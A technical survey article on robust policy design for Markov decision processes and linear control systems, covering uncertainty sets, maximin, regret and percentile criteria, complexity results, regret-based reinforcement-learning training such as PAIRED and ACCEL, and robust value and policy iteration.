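# Robust policy design over sets of environment models: what can be guaranteed, at what cost, as the set grows

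## Environments, policies and uncertainty sets

Robust policy design is the search for a rule of action that performs acceptably in every environment in a stated set, when nobody knows which of those environments is the real one. An engineer writing an autopilot has imperfect estimates of how the aircraft responds to its rudder, and a hospital choosing treatment rules has finite records of how past patients fared. Either could design for the best estimate as if it were exact, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. A robust designer instead writes down a set of descriptions that might be true and looks for a rule that performs acceptably under all of them.

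An environment model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions. A policy, or controller, is a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. The uncertainty set is the set of environment models for which the guarantee should hold. Most of the theory concerns two kinds of environment model, the Markov decision process and the linear system.

### Two kinds of environment model

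A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) for moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The current state and action alone fix the odds of the next state, whatever came before. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t times its face value, and the return of a policy π under the table P is the expected discounted sum:

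R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. It has a starting state, a good state G and a bad state B. In the starting state, action 1 leads to G with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, while action 2 reverses these probabilities. Both G and B always lead back to the start. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. If p = 1, the best policy always takes action 1 and receives a reward on every second step, for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 when γ = 0.9. If p = 0, always taking action 2 gives the same return.

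A policy here may be stationary, which means that its action (or its odds over actions) depends only on the current state, or history-dependent, which means that it may use everything observed so far. When the table P is known, memory is worth nothing: some stationary policy without any randomisation is optimal from every starting state. The usual way to find it is through the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

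where v(s) is the best return obtainable from s. Starting from any guess for v and applying the right-hand side over and over shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ each round. This procedure is value iteration, and much of the later theory asks when it survives the move from one table to a set of them.

In a linear system the state x(t) and the action u(t) are lists of real numbers, and

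x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise.

The matrix A describes how the state evolves without control, and B describes how the action changes it. The state might be a single number, such as the tilt of a pole balanced upright, with x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + noise. Without control, the tilt grows by a fifth at every step. The policy u(t) = −k x(t) turns the equation into x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t) + noise. This system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away, exactly when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so any k between 0.2 and 2.2 works. *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control* (Blondel and Tsitsiklis, 2000) gives the condition for matrices, which is that every eigenvalue (roughly, every factor by which repeated multiplication stretches the state) has magnitude below 1. Under a linear policy u = −Kx, the condition applies to the matrix A − BK.

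Stability has no real counterpart in a finite, discounted MDP. The state cannot diverge because the state set is finite, and discounting keeps the return finite. A poor policy there yields a low return, whereas a poor controller for a linear system can make the state grow without bound.

### The robust problem

Let U be the uncertainty set. The robust problem is

maximise over π: the minimum over P in U of R(π, P).

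The max-min criterion assigns each policy a worst-case value, which is its lowest expected return under any model in the set U, and selects the policy with the highest worst-case value. If the true environment is in U, the policy's expected return is at least its worst-case value. For linear systems, the set contains pairs (A, B), and the minimum requirement is often that one controller stabilize every pair. Other criteria include regret, which compares a policy with the best policy for each model.

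People often read the formula as a game in which an opponent called Nature picks the model where the policy does worst. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) bases its survey on this reading. It helps with proofs, but the environment need not be hostile. The order of moves matters. In the basic version, the designer first commits to a policy, and Nature then picks a model that stays fixed for all time, though the policy can still react to what happens.

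Relying on the best estimate, the nominal model, can lead to poor decisions for two reasons. First, the optimal solution of an MDP can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which are often poorly estimated (El Ghaoui and Nilim, 2005). Second, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes the "optimizer's curse": whoever picks the option with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose return is overestimated, so the actual return is, on average, lower than expected. In a sequential problem, the same mistaken table distorts every decision over the planning period. Robust methods therefore guard against every table whose entries differ from those of the nominal table P̂ by at most ε, the radius of the set.

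In the three-state instance, suppose the designer knows only that p is 0 or 1. A stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability x reaches G with probability x in one model and 1 − x in the other, so its worst-case value is highest at x = 1/2. That value is 2.37, half of what the designer could achieve in either model if it were known. A history-dependent policy can instead choose its first action by a fair coin toss and use the resulting state, G or B, to identify the right action for every later step. Its value is γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)), about 4.29. The rule that memory is worthless therefore fails with as few as two models.

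### Two origins

Control theorists and operations researchers came to this problem separately. By the mid-1970s the leading method for linear systems was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design, which computes an optimal controller assuming the model is accurate. In *Editorial*, a chronology by participants in the field, Safonov and Fan (1997) recount that an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and that a study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also gave disappointing results. The word "robust" entered the control vocabulary in 1976. Two years later John Doyle showed by a simple counterexample that an LQG controller can have a vanishingly small stability margin, so that a tiny error in the model can destabilise it. In 1981 George Zames introduced H-infinity control, which designs against the worst case over a class of signals or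 errors. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, which measures how much error of a known pattern a control loop tolerates.

Silver (1963) studied the subject for MDPs in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Satia and Lave (1973) formulated it both as a game and in Bayesian terms, and adapted policy iteration (which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it) to the max-min problem. According to Ou and Bi, most later work bounded the probabilities by linear constraints, which required solving linear programs at every iteration and often produced overcautious policies. In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, independently, El Ghaoui and Nilim extended value iteration to sets of models, using uncertainty sets with a firmer statistical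 basis. Their method requires the unknown probabilities at different states to vary independently, a property called rectangularity.

### Four kinds of size, four kinds of difficulty

"The set is large" can mean that it has many members, that its radius is large, that its parameters can vary separately, or that its limits are unknown. "The problem is harder" can mean that the guarantee is weaker, that the computation takes longer, that more data is needed, or that no adequate controller exists. These kinds of size and difficulty do not all increase together.

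Adding models to the set can never raise the worst-case value, because the minimum over a larger set is never higher. How far the value falls depends on which models are added. Suppose p in the three-state instance ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1 instead of just its two ends. The set now has infinitely many members, yet the coin-tossing policy still guarantees 2.37. The guarantee of the policy with memory, however, drops from 4.29 to 2.37. This drop is due entirely to p = 1/2, where the two actions are identical and there is nothing useful to learn. Adding a thousand models close to p = 1 instead would have lowered the guarantee far less.

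The radius of an uncertainty set is separate from the number of tables in it, since even a tiny ball around a nominal model contains infinitely many. More data can reduce the radius. The error of an estimated probability shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the radius takes about four times as many observations, and every state-action pair needs its own.

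Shrinking an uncertainty set by coupling its unknown probabilities can strengthen the guarantee but make it harder to compute. Suilen and colleagues describe an MDP with three unknown probabilities, two attached to different actions in one state and the third to another state. In their first uncertainty set, each probability lies anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. In their last, the first probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the second is twice the first, and the third equals the first. This coupled set is a line segment inside the box of free values, so its worst-case value is at least as good as the box's and usually better. However, it lacks the independence between states that step-by-step computation relies on. Grand-Clément proves that for general coupled sets, even convex ones, computing the worst-case value of a single fixed policy can be intractable.

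Sometimes no controller of the desired kind exists, and this too can happen with very few models. If nobody knows which way the pole's motor is wired, the model is x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t), with b equal to +1 or −1. The first case requires k between 0.2 and 2.2 and the second requires k between −2.2 and −0.2, so no fixed k satisfies both, however much computing power is available. A controller with memory can stabilize the pole in either case (without noise, a single push reveals the sign of b), so anyone claiming that no controller exists has to specify which controllers they mean.

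If nobody knows the limits of the set, the designer has to choose them from data or by judgement, and the true environment may lie outside. In that case the optimisation still returns a policy and a worst-case return, but the policy may do worse than that in the true environment. A very wide set reduces this danger but leads to conservatism, which means giving up return in likely environments to protect against unlikely or impossible ones.

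### What "intractable" means

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, usually for the worst input of each length. Four of these classes recur in the literature on robust policies.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Researchers generally treat these as the efficiently solvable problems, which is a good match in practice.

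NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP. Most theorists believe that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length, however long the computation runs. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete. Since PSPACE contains NP, proving a problem PSPACE-complete is very strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it.

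A problem is undecidable if no algorithm halts with the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. Undecidability does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

The survey by Blondel and Tsitsiklis shows that questions about stability fall into three of these classes. Deciding whether a single matrix A is stable is in P, because it is enough to solve the linear equation A X Aᵀ + I = X for X and check that the solution is positive definite. If each entry of the matrix can vary over its own interval, deciding whether every matrix in the family is stable is NP-hard for continuous-time systems, where stability means that all eigenvalues have negative real parts. The problem remains NP-hard when only some of the entries in a single row and a single column vary. Given two matrices, it is undecidable whether some product of them, in any order and with any number of repetitions,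 is stable.

So a set of two matrices can be harder to analyze than an infinite set. Kharitonov proved in 1978, for example, that if the coefficients of a polynomial range over independent intervals, every polynomial in the family is stable (all its roots have negative real parts) exactly when four particular ones are. Four checks are enough for this infinite family because of how the unknowns enter the problem.

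Hardness results also don't rule out useful algorithms. An NP-hardness proof implies that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every input, but engineers routinely solve many NP-hard problems, exactly or approximately, on the inputs they meet. For some, such as packing a knapsack with the most valuable load, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum. But Blondel and Tsitsiklis report that, unless P equals NP, no comparable approximation scheme exists for the robust problem of finding how far the intervals around a nominal matrix can widen, in proportion, before the family contains a singular matrix, one with no inverse.

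## What is guaranteed: worst case, regret or probability

Four criteria are in common use for ranking policies when nobody knows which environment model is true: the worst-case value, worst-case regret, a percentile of the return, and the average return. Each gives a different guarantee, and they can produce different rankings even when the choice is between two actions.

### Four criteria

As before, U is the uncertainty set and R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under model P. The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, the minimum of R(π, P) over U. The policy's expected return is at least this value as long as the true model is in U.

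Regret measures a policy against what was achievable in the same model. The worst-case regret of π is

G(π) = max over P in U of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ],

and the minimax regret rule picks the policy with the lowest G. Whichever model in U is true, the policy then falls short of the best policy for that model by at most G(π). This is not a floor, because the return can still be very low in a model where no policy does well. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, credit maximin to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage.

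The remaining two criteria need a probability distribution f over models, which may be a prior or may already take data into account. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the percentile criterion. The designer fixes a failure probability α below 1/2 and looks for the policy π and the largest number y such that

Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − α, with P drawn from f.

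With α = 0.05, the expected return is at least y with probability 95%, if f represents the uncertainty fairly. This probability concerns which model is true. R is an expectation over runs, so a single run can still return less than y even when the policy meets its percentile guarantee.

The average criterion maximises the mean of R(π, P) when P is drawn from f, but guarantees nothing about any particular model. When the set is a short list of models, the average is a weighted sum over them. Because these multi-model problems are NP-hard, earlier exact methods could solve only small instances, as Steimle et al. (2021) report in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*. The percentile problem is also NP-hard in general. Delage and Mannor found an exception, described in the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). If the transitions are known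 and only the rewards are uncertain, with a Gaussian prior, the percentile problem becomes a convex program that standard solvers handle efficiently.

### When the set grows

As the previous section noted, adding models to U cannot raise the best worst-case value, and it also cannot lower the best worst-case regret. If a larger set U′ contains U, each policy's maximum regret over U′ is at least its maximum regret over U, so the smallest maximum regret any policy can achieve is also at least as high over U′.

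Both results hold for sets of any shape, as long as the designer chooses from the same policies both times. No similar rule holds for the percentile or the average. Adding models to the list means redistributing the probability in f, so both can rise if the new models are favourable.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a designer must choose once between a safe action, which pays 0.5, and a risky action, which pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The best estimate of p is 0.8, and the true p lies within r of that estimate. The risky action has expected return p, so a designer who trusted the estimate would choose the risky action.

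The worst-case value of the risky action is 0.8 − r. It drops to 0.5, the value of the safe action, at r = 0.3, and for any larger radius the maximin rule picks the safe action. Randomising does not help, because playing the risky action with probability x has a worst-case return of 0.5 + x(0.3 − r). This is linear in x, so one of the two pure actions is always at least as good as any mixture.

The regret rule selects the risky action up to a much larger r. The regret of playing safe is greatest at the highest possible p. Once r reaches 0.2, p can equal 1, so the safe action's worst-case regret stays at 0.5. The regret of playing risky is greatest at the lowest possible p, where it equals r − 0.3 (or zero, if r is below 0.3). Among unmixed actions, the risky one therefore has the lower worst-case regret until r = 0.8, where p can take any value and the two actions tie at 0.5.

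Under the regret rule, mixing does help. Take r = 0.5, so that p lies between 0.3 and 1. A policy that plays risky with probability x has regret 0.2x if p = 0.3 and 0.5(1 − x) if p = 1, and less for the values of p in between. Its worst-case regret is smallest when these two are equal, at x = 5/7, where it is 1/7, or about 0.14. Always playing risky has a worst-case regret of 0.2. However, the mixture has a worst-case return of 0.36, compared with 0.5 for the safe action.

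To apply the other two criteria at r = 0.5, let f make every p between 0.3 and 1 equally likely.

| Criterion at r = 0.5 | Risky | Safe | Choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.30 | 0.50 | safe |
| Worst-case regret | 0.20 | 0.50 | risky |
| Return guaranteed with 90% probability | 0.37 | 0.50 | safe |
| Average return | 0.65 | 0.50 | risky |

How cautious the percentile criterion is depends on α. If the designer asks for only 70% probability, the risky action's figure rises to 0.51 and the criterion selects it. Regret and the average select the same action at every radius in this example because, for unmixed actions, both depend on whether the midpoint of the range of p is above 0.5. They could select different actions under a prior that put more weight on low values of p.

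### Models in which nothing can be done

Adding an environment in which every action gives a reward of 0 makes every policy's worst-case value 0, so the maximin rule no longer distinguishes between policies. The regret figures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1/7 don't change, because the best achievable return in the new environment is also 0 and no policy falls short of it. The ranking by average return also stays the same, because giving the new environment probability w multiplies every policy's average by 1 − w. The percentile criterion can still distinguish between policies only while w is at most α. If w is greater, every policy's guaranteed return is 0.

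Something similar happens in the three-state instance from the previous section when p can be anything from 0 to 1. No policy can have a worst-case value above 2.37, because none can do better than that when p = 1/2. One policy that reaches this limit tosses a coin endlessly, and another tosses a coin once and then keeps or switches its action according to the result. The maximin rule therefore rates them equally, although the second does at least as well for every p and far better when p is 0 or 1. The second policy, which learns, has a worst-case regret of 0.73, compared with 2.37 for the first.

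A single environment in which no policy can succeed can make maximin select the wrong policy. Dennis and colleagues give a two-environment example in which one policy scores 0 in both, while another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the first because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret avoids this kind of mistake when outcomes divide into successes and failures and the gap between the two classes is wider than the spread within either. In that case, if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, every minimax regret policy does too.

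Averaging lacks this property. In another of Dennis and colleagues' examples, policy A pays 75 in each of five environments, while five other policies each pay 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. Under equal weights those five average 80, so averaging ranks them all above A, even though A never fails. Among policies that don't randomize, minimax regret selects A, whose regret is 25 everywhere, while each of the others has a worst-case regret of 100. If the designer allows randomization, however, minimax regret ranks a policy that picks one of the five at random above A, because its expected return is 80 in every environment and its regret is therefore only 20. The theorem counts that expected return as a success, although the policy fails one time in five.

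### Is the worst case too cautious?

The argument for maximin has four premises:

1. The true model lies in U.
2. The designer has no trustworthy probabilities for the members of U.
3. The designer needs a return that the policy will deliver whichever member is true, and values raising that return above any gain in the better models.
4. The highest return that a policy can deliver in every member of U is its worst-case value.

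The designer should therefore choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. The last premise is a matter of definition. Coverage and the lack of probabilities are claims about what the designer knows, and the need for a floor is a judgement about what matters. That judgement is easy to defend for an aircraft, where the difference between a good flight and an excellent one is trivial compared with a crash, but much harder to defend for a warehouse that reorders stock every week.

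The usual objection is that the resulting policies are too conservative, and Xu and Mannor open *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* with it. They are conservative because the least favourable models in U determine the choice, however improbable those models are. Designers usually have some idea of which models are probable, and the return given up in those can far exceed the loss avoided in the improbable ones. In the safe-or-risky example at r = 0.35, maximin picks the safe action, which gains 0.05 if p is at its lowest value, 0.45, but loses 0.3 if p is 0.8, as the designer believes.

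Defenders of the worst case reply that an overcautious policy is a sign that the set is too large. A designer who thinks p = 0.45 too improbable to plan for should not have put it in U. With a radius below 0.3, the same criterion selects the risky action. On this view, the set represents what the designer thinks possible, and the criterion only determines which policy follows from it.

The percentile criterion judges a policy by the return it achieves with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α. If a set contains the true model with at least that probability, then a policy's return is at least its worst-case value over the set with the same probability. Maximising the worst case over such a set therefore gives a valid percentile guarantee, though not necessarily the best one. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an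 example in which a single action leads to one of three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with mean probabilities of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The worst-case return over a standard set that contains the true probabilities with 80% confidence is 0.025. The return that can be guaranteed with 80% probability is 0.17 by their calculation (solving their formula exactly gives about 0.15). The set is larger than necessary because it guards against errors in every direction, when the only error that matters is underestimating the probability of the third outcome. Lobo and colleagues also prove that sets of this kind can grow with the number of states, and that smaller sets with the same percentile guarantee need not.

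So the reply is right about much of the conservatism that people complain of, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, for two reasons. First, the designer must either include a model in the set or exclude it, and so can't express the view that p = 0.45 is unlikely but possible. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) offers a compromise, a sequence of nested sets that each have their own confidence level. Second, the set may be exactly right and still contain a hopeless environment. Deleting that environment just to get a usable answer would misstate what the designer believes. In that case the worst-case criterion is at fault, and regret or an average is the better choice.

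Minimising regret can leave the worst-case return too low. If any expected return below 0.4 means ruin, the mixture that minimises regret at r = 0.5 is unacceptable because its return can be as low as 0.36, and the safe action is the only sensible choice of the two. A designer who is unsure how to choose can first compute the whole trade-off between nominal and worst-case performance. Xu and Mannor's earlier paper does this for MDPs by finding all the policies that no other policy beats on both. In the safe-or-risky example at r = 0.5, each extra 10 percentage points of probability on the risky action raises the return at p = 0.8 by 0.03 and lowers the worst-case return by 0.02.

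### Training against regret

These criteria also apply to reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation. The criterion depends on how the training environments are chosen. Domain randomisation draws them from a fixed distribution, so the network learns to do well on average. Adversarial training instead uses a second learner to build environments where the policy scores badly, which amounts to maximin. If nothing limits what this adversary can build, it soon learns to build environments that no policy can solve.

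In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a method that rewards the adversary for regret. Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each environment, which is unknown, so PAIRED trains a third learner, the antagonist, to stand in for it. The adversary builds an environment, the antagonist and the trainee policy both attempt it several times, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the trainee's average. An unsolvable maze gives the adversary no reward, since both learners score zero. The reward is highest for environments that the antagonist can solve and the trainee can't yet. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the trained policy is a minimax regret policy, but training isn't guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

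In the experiments, the adversary placed the learner, the goal and the obstacles in a grid maze, and the learner saw only its surroundings. Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained policies on mazes that people had designed, with ten trials for each of five training runs. On a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED policies reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for maximin training and none for domain randomisation. On a harder one, called Maze, PAIRED policies reached the goal in 18% of trials, and policies from the other two methods never did.

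*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a different failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Its standard example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" produce the same behaviour in nearly all of these mazes, so training on average performance hardly penalises a mouse that learns to go to the corner.

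They prove a result for each criterion. Let ε be the amount by which imperfect training may fall short of the optimum, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If the two goals diverge in at most a fraction ε of training mazes, then some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal wherever they diverge. The result does not show whether training will find such a policy. By contrast, any policy within ε of minimax regret is within ε of the best return on every mixture of mazes from the set. The proof relies on the policy seeing the whole maze, because a policy that sees which environment it is in can be optimal in all of them, which makes the lowest achievable worst-case regret zero. In the safe-or-risky example, the policy cannot observe p before acting, and the lowest achievable regret at r = 0.5 is 1/7.

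Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-worlds: one with cheese in the corner, one with cheese that usually lies on a dish, and a maze of keys and chests in which hoarding keys is the wrong goal. They varied the share of training mazes that could reveal a wrong goal from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested almost entirely on mazes of that kind. Domain randomisation needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and train on those. In the corner world, all of them learned the right goal at a share of 1%, and some did at lower shares. The best performer, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored mazes. It performed well in all three worlds at every share above zero, provided it had the exact best return for each maze.

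That proviso matters because nobody can calculate the best return outside small grid-worlds. When ACCEL estimated it as the highest return seen so far in that maze, it did worse than domain randomisation in the key world, where high returns are hard to find by chance. The regret-based runs also took nearly twice as much computing time, though the researchers gave every method the same number of policy-update steps.

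Maximin training failed in these worlds for the same reason as in the dead environment. When the adversary in the corner world looked for low returns instead of high regret, under most training mixtures around 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner mazes. The resulting policies performed poorly even in mazes where the cheese was in its usual place.

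Regret-based training can only prepare a policy for mazes that the adversary can find or build. When the training mixture contained no mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, ACCEL's policies learned the wrong goal unless its edits could move the cheese.

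## Sets that allow step-by-step computation

Value iteration is fast on a known table because it picks the best action in each state separately, given values for the possible next states, instead of comparing whole policies. These choices always fit together into one policy. In a robust version, Nature's choices must also fit together, so that the worst transition probabilities for each state, found separately, form one table in the uncertainty set U. Rectangular sets have this property, and they come in two kinds.

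### Two kinds of rectangular set

Take an MDP with two uncertain states, s and t, and two actions in each. Every action leads either to a good next state or to a bad one, so there are four unknown probabilities of reaching the good one:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State s | p₁ | p₂ |
| State t | p₃ | p₄ |

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, all four entries vary independently, so learning p₁ exactly would reveal nothing about the other three. An s-rectangular set may tie together entries in the same row, for instance by requiring p₂ = 1 − p₁, but never entries in different rows. A set that requires p₃ = p₁ is coupled and therefore not rectangular at all. In symbols, let U(s,a) be the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s, and let U(s) be the set of possible combinations of distributions for all the actions in s. Then

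(s,a)-rectangular: U = product over all s and a of U(s,a)

s-rectangular: U = product over all s of U(s).

Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the converse fails. In the three-state instance, the unknown p affects only the starting state, where action 1 leads to G with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p. The set is therefore s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. If p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best worst-case value is 2.37. Making the set (s,a)-rectangular means giving each action its own free probability. In the worst case, both actions then always lead to B, and the value drops to 0.

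In applications, designers usually start from an estimated table and allow errors up to some radius. If each state-action pair has its own radius, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If a single radius per state limits the total error over that state's actions, the set is s-rectangular, and Nature cannot make the largest possible error for every action at once.

### The robust Bellman operator

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator T turns a list of values v, one for each state, into a new list:

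(Tv)(s) = max over a: min over p in U(s,a): Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

This is the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimisation added for each action. For an s-rectangular set, the designer chooses odds x(a) over the actions, and Nature then chooses a combination P from U(s):

(Tv)(s) = max over x: min over P in U(s): Σ x(a) P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

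Here the sum runs over both actions and next states.

The operator T is a contraction, which means that applying it to two lists multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Suppose that v and w differ by at most d in every state. For any fixed action and distribution p, the sum computed from v exceeds the sum computed from w by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and the probabilities add up to 1. This holds for every p, so it also holds after taking the minimum over p and then the maximum over actions. Swapping v and w gives the same bound in the other direction. Repeated application of T therefore converges from any starting list to v*, the only list with Tv* = v*.

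Grand-Clément points out that this proof does not use rectangularity. The operator has a unique fixed point for any closed set U, but without rectangularity the fixed point may not be the worst-case value under any model in U.

Once the designer fixes a stationary policy, Nature chooses the transition probabilities in each state, with the designer's rewards as its losses. If the set is rectangular, so that the choices in different states are independent, Nature faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the available distributions. By the standard theory, Nature then has a best stationary reply, and a single table is the worst from every starting state. In a coupled set, the distributions that are worst for each state separately may not form a table in U, in which case the fixed point can lie below the true worst-case value.

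### The inner minimisation

Each round of computation solves the minimisation inside T many times, so the time each minimisation takes matters. Suppose an action leads to three next states with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 10, 5 and 0. The nominal expected value is 6.5. Let U(s,a) contain every distribution within L1 distance 0.4 of the nominal one, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries.

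Moving probability from one state to another changes two entries by the same amount, so a radius of 0.4 allows Nature to move 0.2. Nature does the most damage by moving it from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The worst distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which lowers the expected value to 4.5.

The same method works for any number of next states. It sorts them by value, adds half the radius to the probability of the worst state, and takes the same amount from the best, moving on to the next best if the best state's probability reaches zero. With a radius of 1.2, Nature can move 0.6, taking 0.5 from the first state and 0.1 from the second, and the expected value is 1.0. The method takes one sort, whatever the radius, even though the set contains infinitely many distributions.

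A larger radius therefore lowers the worst-case return but does not increase computing time. In this example, the worst-case expected value is 6.5 − 5δ for any radius δ up to 1. If another action always leads to a state worth 5, a designer who trusts the nominal probabilities still prefers the first action, but a robust designer switches to the second once δ exceeds 0.3. Fast algorithms also exist for sets based on other distances, including the largest error in any entry (L∞) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratios.

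The number of tables in the set matters just as little. An MDP with 20 states and two actions in each has 40 state-action pairs. If each pair has two candidate distributions and the candidates combine freely, the set contains 2⁴⁰ tables, about a trillion, but a round of robust value iteration needs only 80 expected values. The trillion tables are manageable because they include every combination of the candidates. By contrast, maximising the worst case over two arbitrary tables is NP-hard in general.

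### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration for an (s,a)-rectangular set works as follows.

1. Start from any list of values, such as all zeros.
2. For each state and action, solve the inner minimisation using the current values.
3. Give each state the largest of the numbers found for its actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of v*.
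5. In each state, choose an action that attains the maximum.

For an s-rectangular set, steps 2 and 3 become a single max-min problem in each state, over the designer's odds and Nature's probabilities. In the three-state instance with p anywhere between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the first round gives G a value of 1 and leaves the other two states at 0. In the second round, even odds are best in the starting state, and they raise its value to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The third round raises G to 1.405 and B to 0.405, and the fourth raises the starting state to 0.81. The values converge to 2.37 for the starting state, 3.13 for G and 2.13 for B.

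Grand-Clément's bound on the number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ). For an accuracy of 0.01 in this instance, the bound is 70 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 922 with γ = 0.99. The policy can be less accurate than the values. Its worst-case value is guaranteed to be within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best, which is 0.18 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

Robust policy iteration keeps a complete policy and improves it. For (s,a)-rectangular sets it repeats three steps.

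1. Evaluate the current policy by computing its worst-case value from every state.
2. For each state and action, solve the inner minimisation using those values, and compare the result with the state's current value.
3. If some actions give an improvement, switch to the best action in each state and return to step 1. Otherwise stop, because the policy is optimal.

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, evaluate a policy with a single linear program. The policy's worst-case values form the largest list v for which v(s) is at most the immediate reward plus γ Σ p(s′) v(s′), for every state s and every distribution p that Nature could choose there. This gives infinitely many constraints, but if linear inequalities define each U(s,a), duality replaces them with finitely many constraints and some extra variables. They also add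 a test that permanently discards actions that no optimal policy uses.

They compared the two methods on measuring how differently two states of an MDP behave. They show that this problem is equivalent to solving an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP whose states are pairs of the original states. The tests used Frozen Lake, a standard grid world with holes to avoid. On a 5-by-5 grid, which has 625 pairs, value iteration took 143 rounds and 333 seconds. Policy iteration took about 7 rounds and 15 seconds, or 12 seconds with the discarding test. On a 10-by-10 grid, value iteration took 5,298 seconds and policy iteration took 392, or 314 with the discarding test. Neither method solved the 20-by-20 grid, because value iteration reached the two-hour limit and policy iteration ran out of memory during its first evaluation.

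These times come from one family of problems and one implementation, in which both methods used a linear-programming solver. Where sorting can solve the inner minimisation, each round of value iteration takes much less computation, which could change the result of the comparison.

For convex s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément's 2026 notes give versions of both algorithms. General methods for max-min problems can carry out each state's update, and faster special methods exist for L1 and L∞ sets. Both algorithms shrink the error by at least the factor γ in each round. However, each round of policy iteration takes much more computation because it also has to solve Nature's whole MDP. Policy iteration may also keep improving forever, because there are infinitely many randomised policies.

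The notes also outline a method that replaces the iterations with one convex optimisation problem. T is generally neither convex nor concave in v, so the method subtracts a small penalty, with weight 1/b, for choosing action probabilities far from uniform, and works with exp(b·v) instead of v. The operator is concave in these new variables, and a convex program can find its fixed point. With k actions, the penalty lowers each value by at most log(k)/(b(1 − γ)). In the three-state instance, an error of 0.01 would need b to be about 700. The exponentials would then exceed e²⁰⁰⁰, far beyond the range of ordinary computer arithmetic, so any practical version would have to rescale the problem.

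### Why one case needs randomisation

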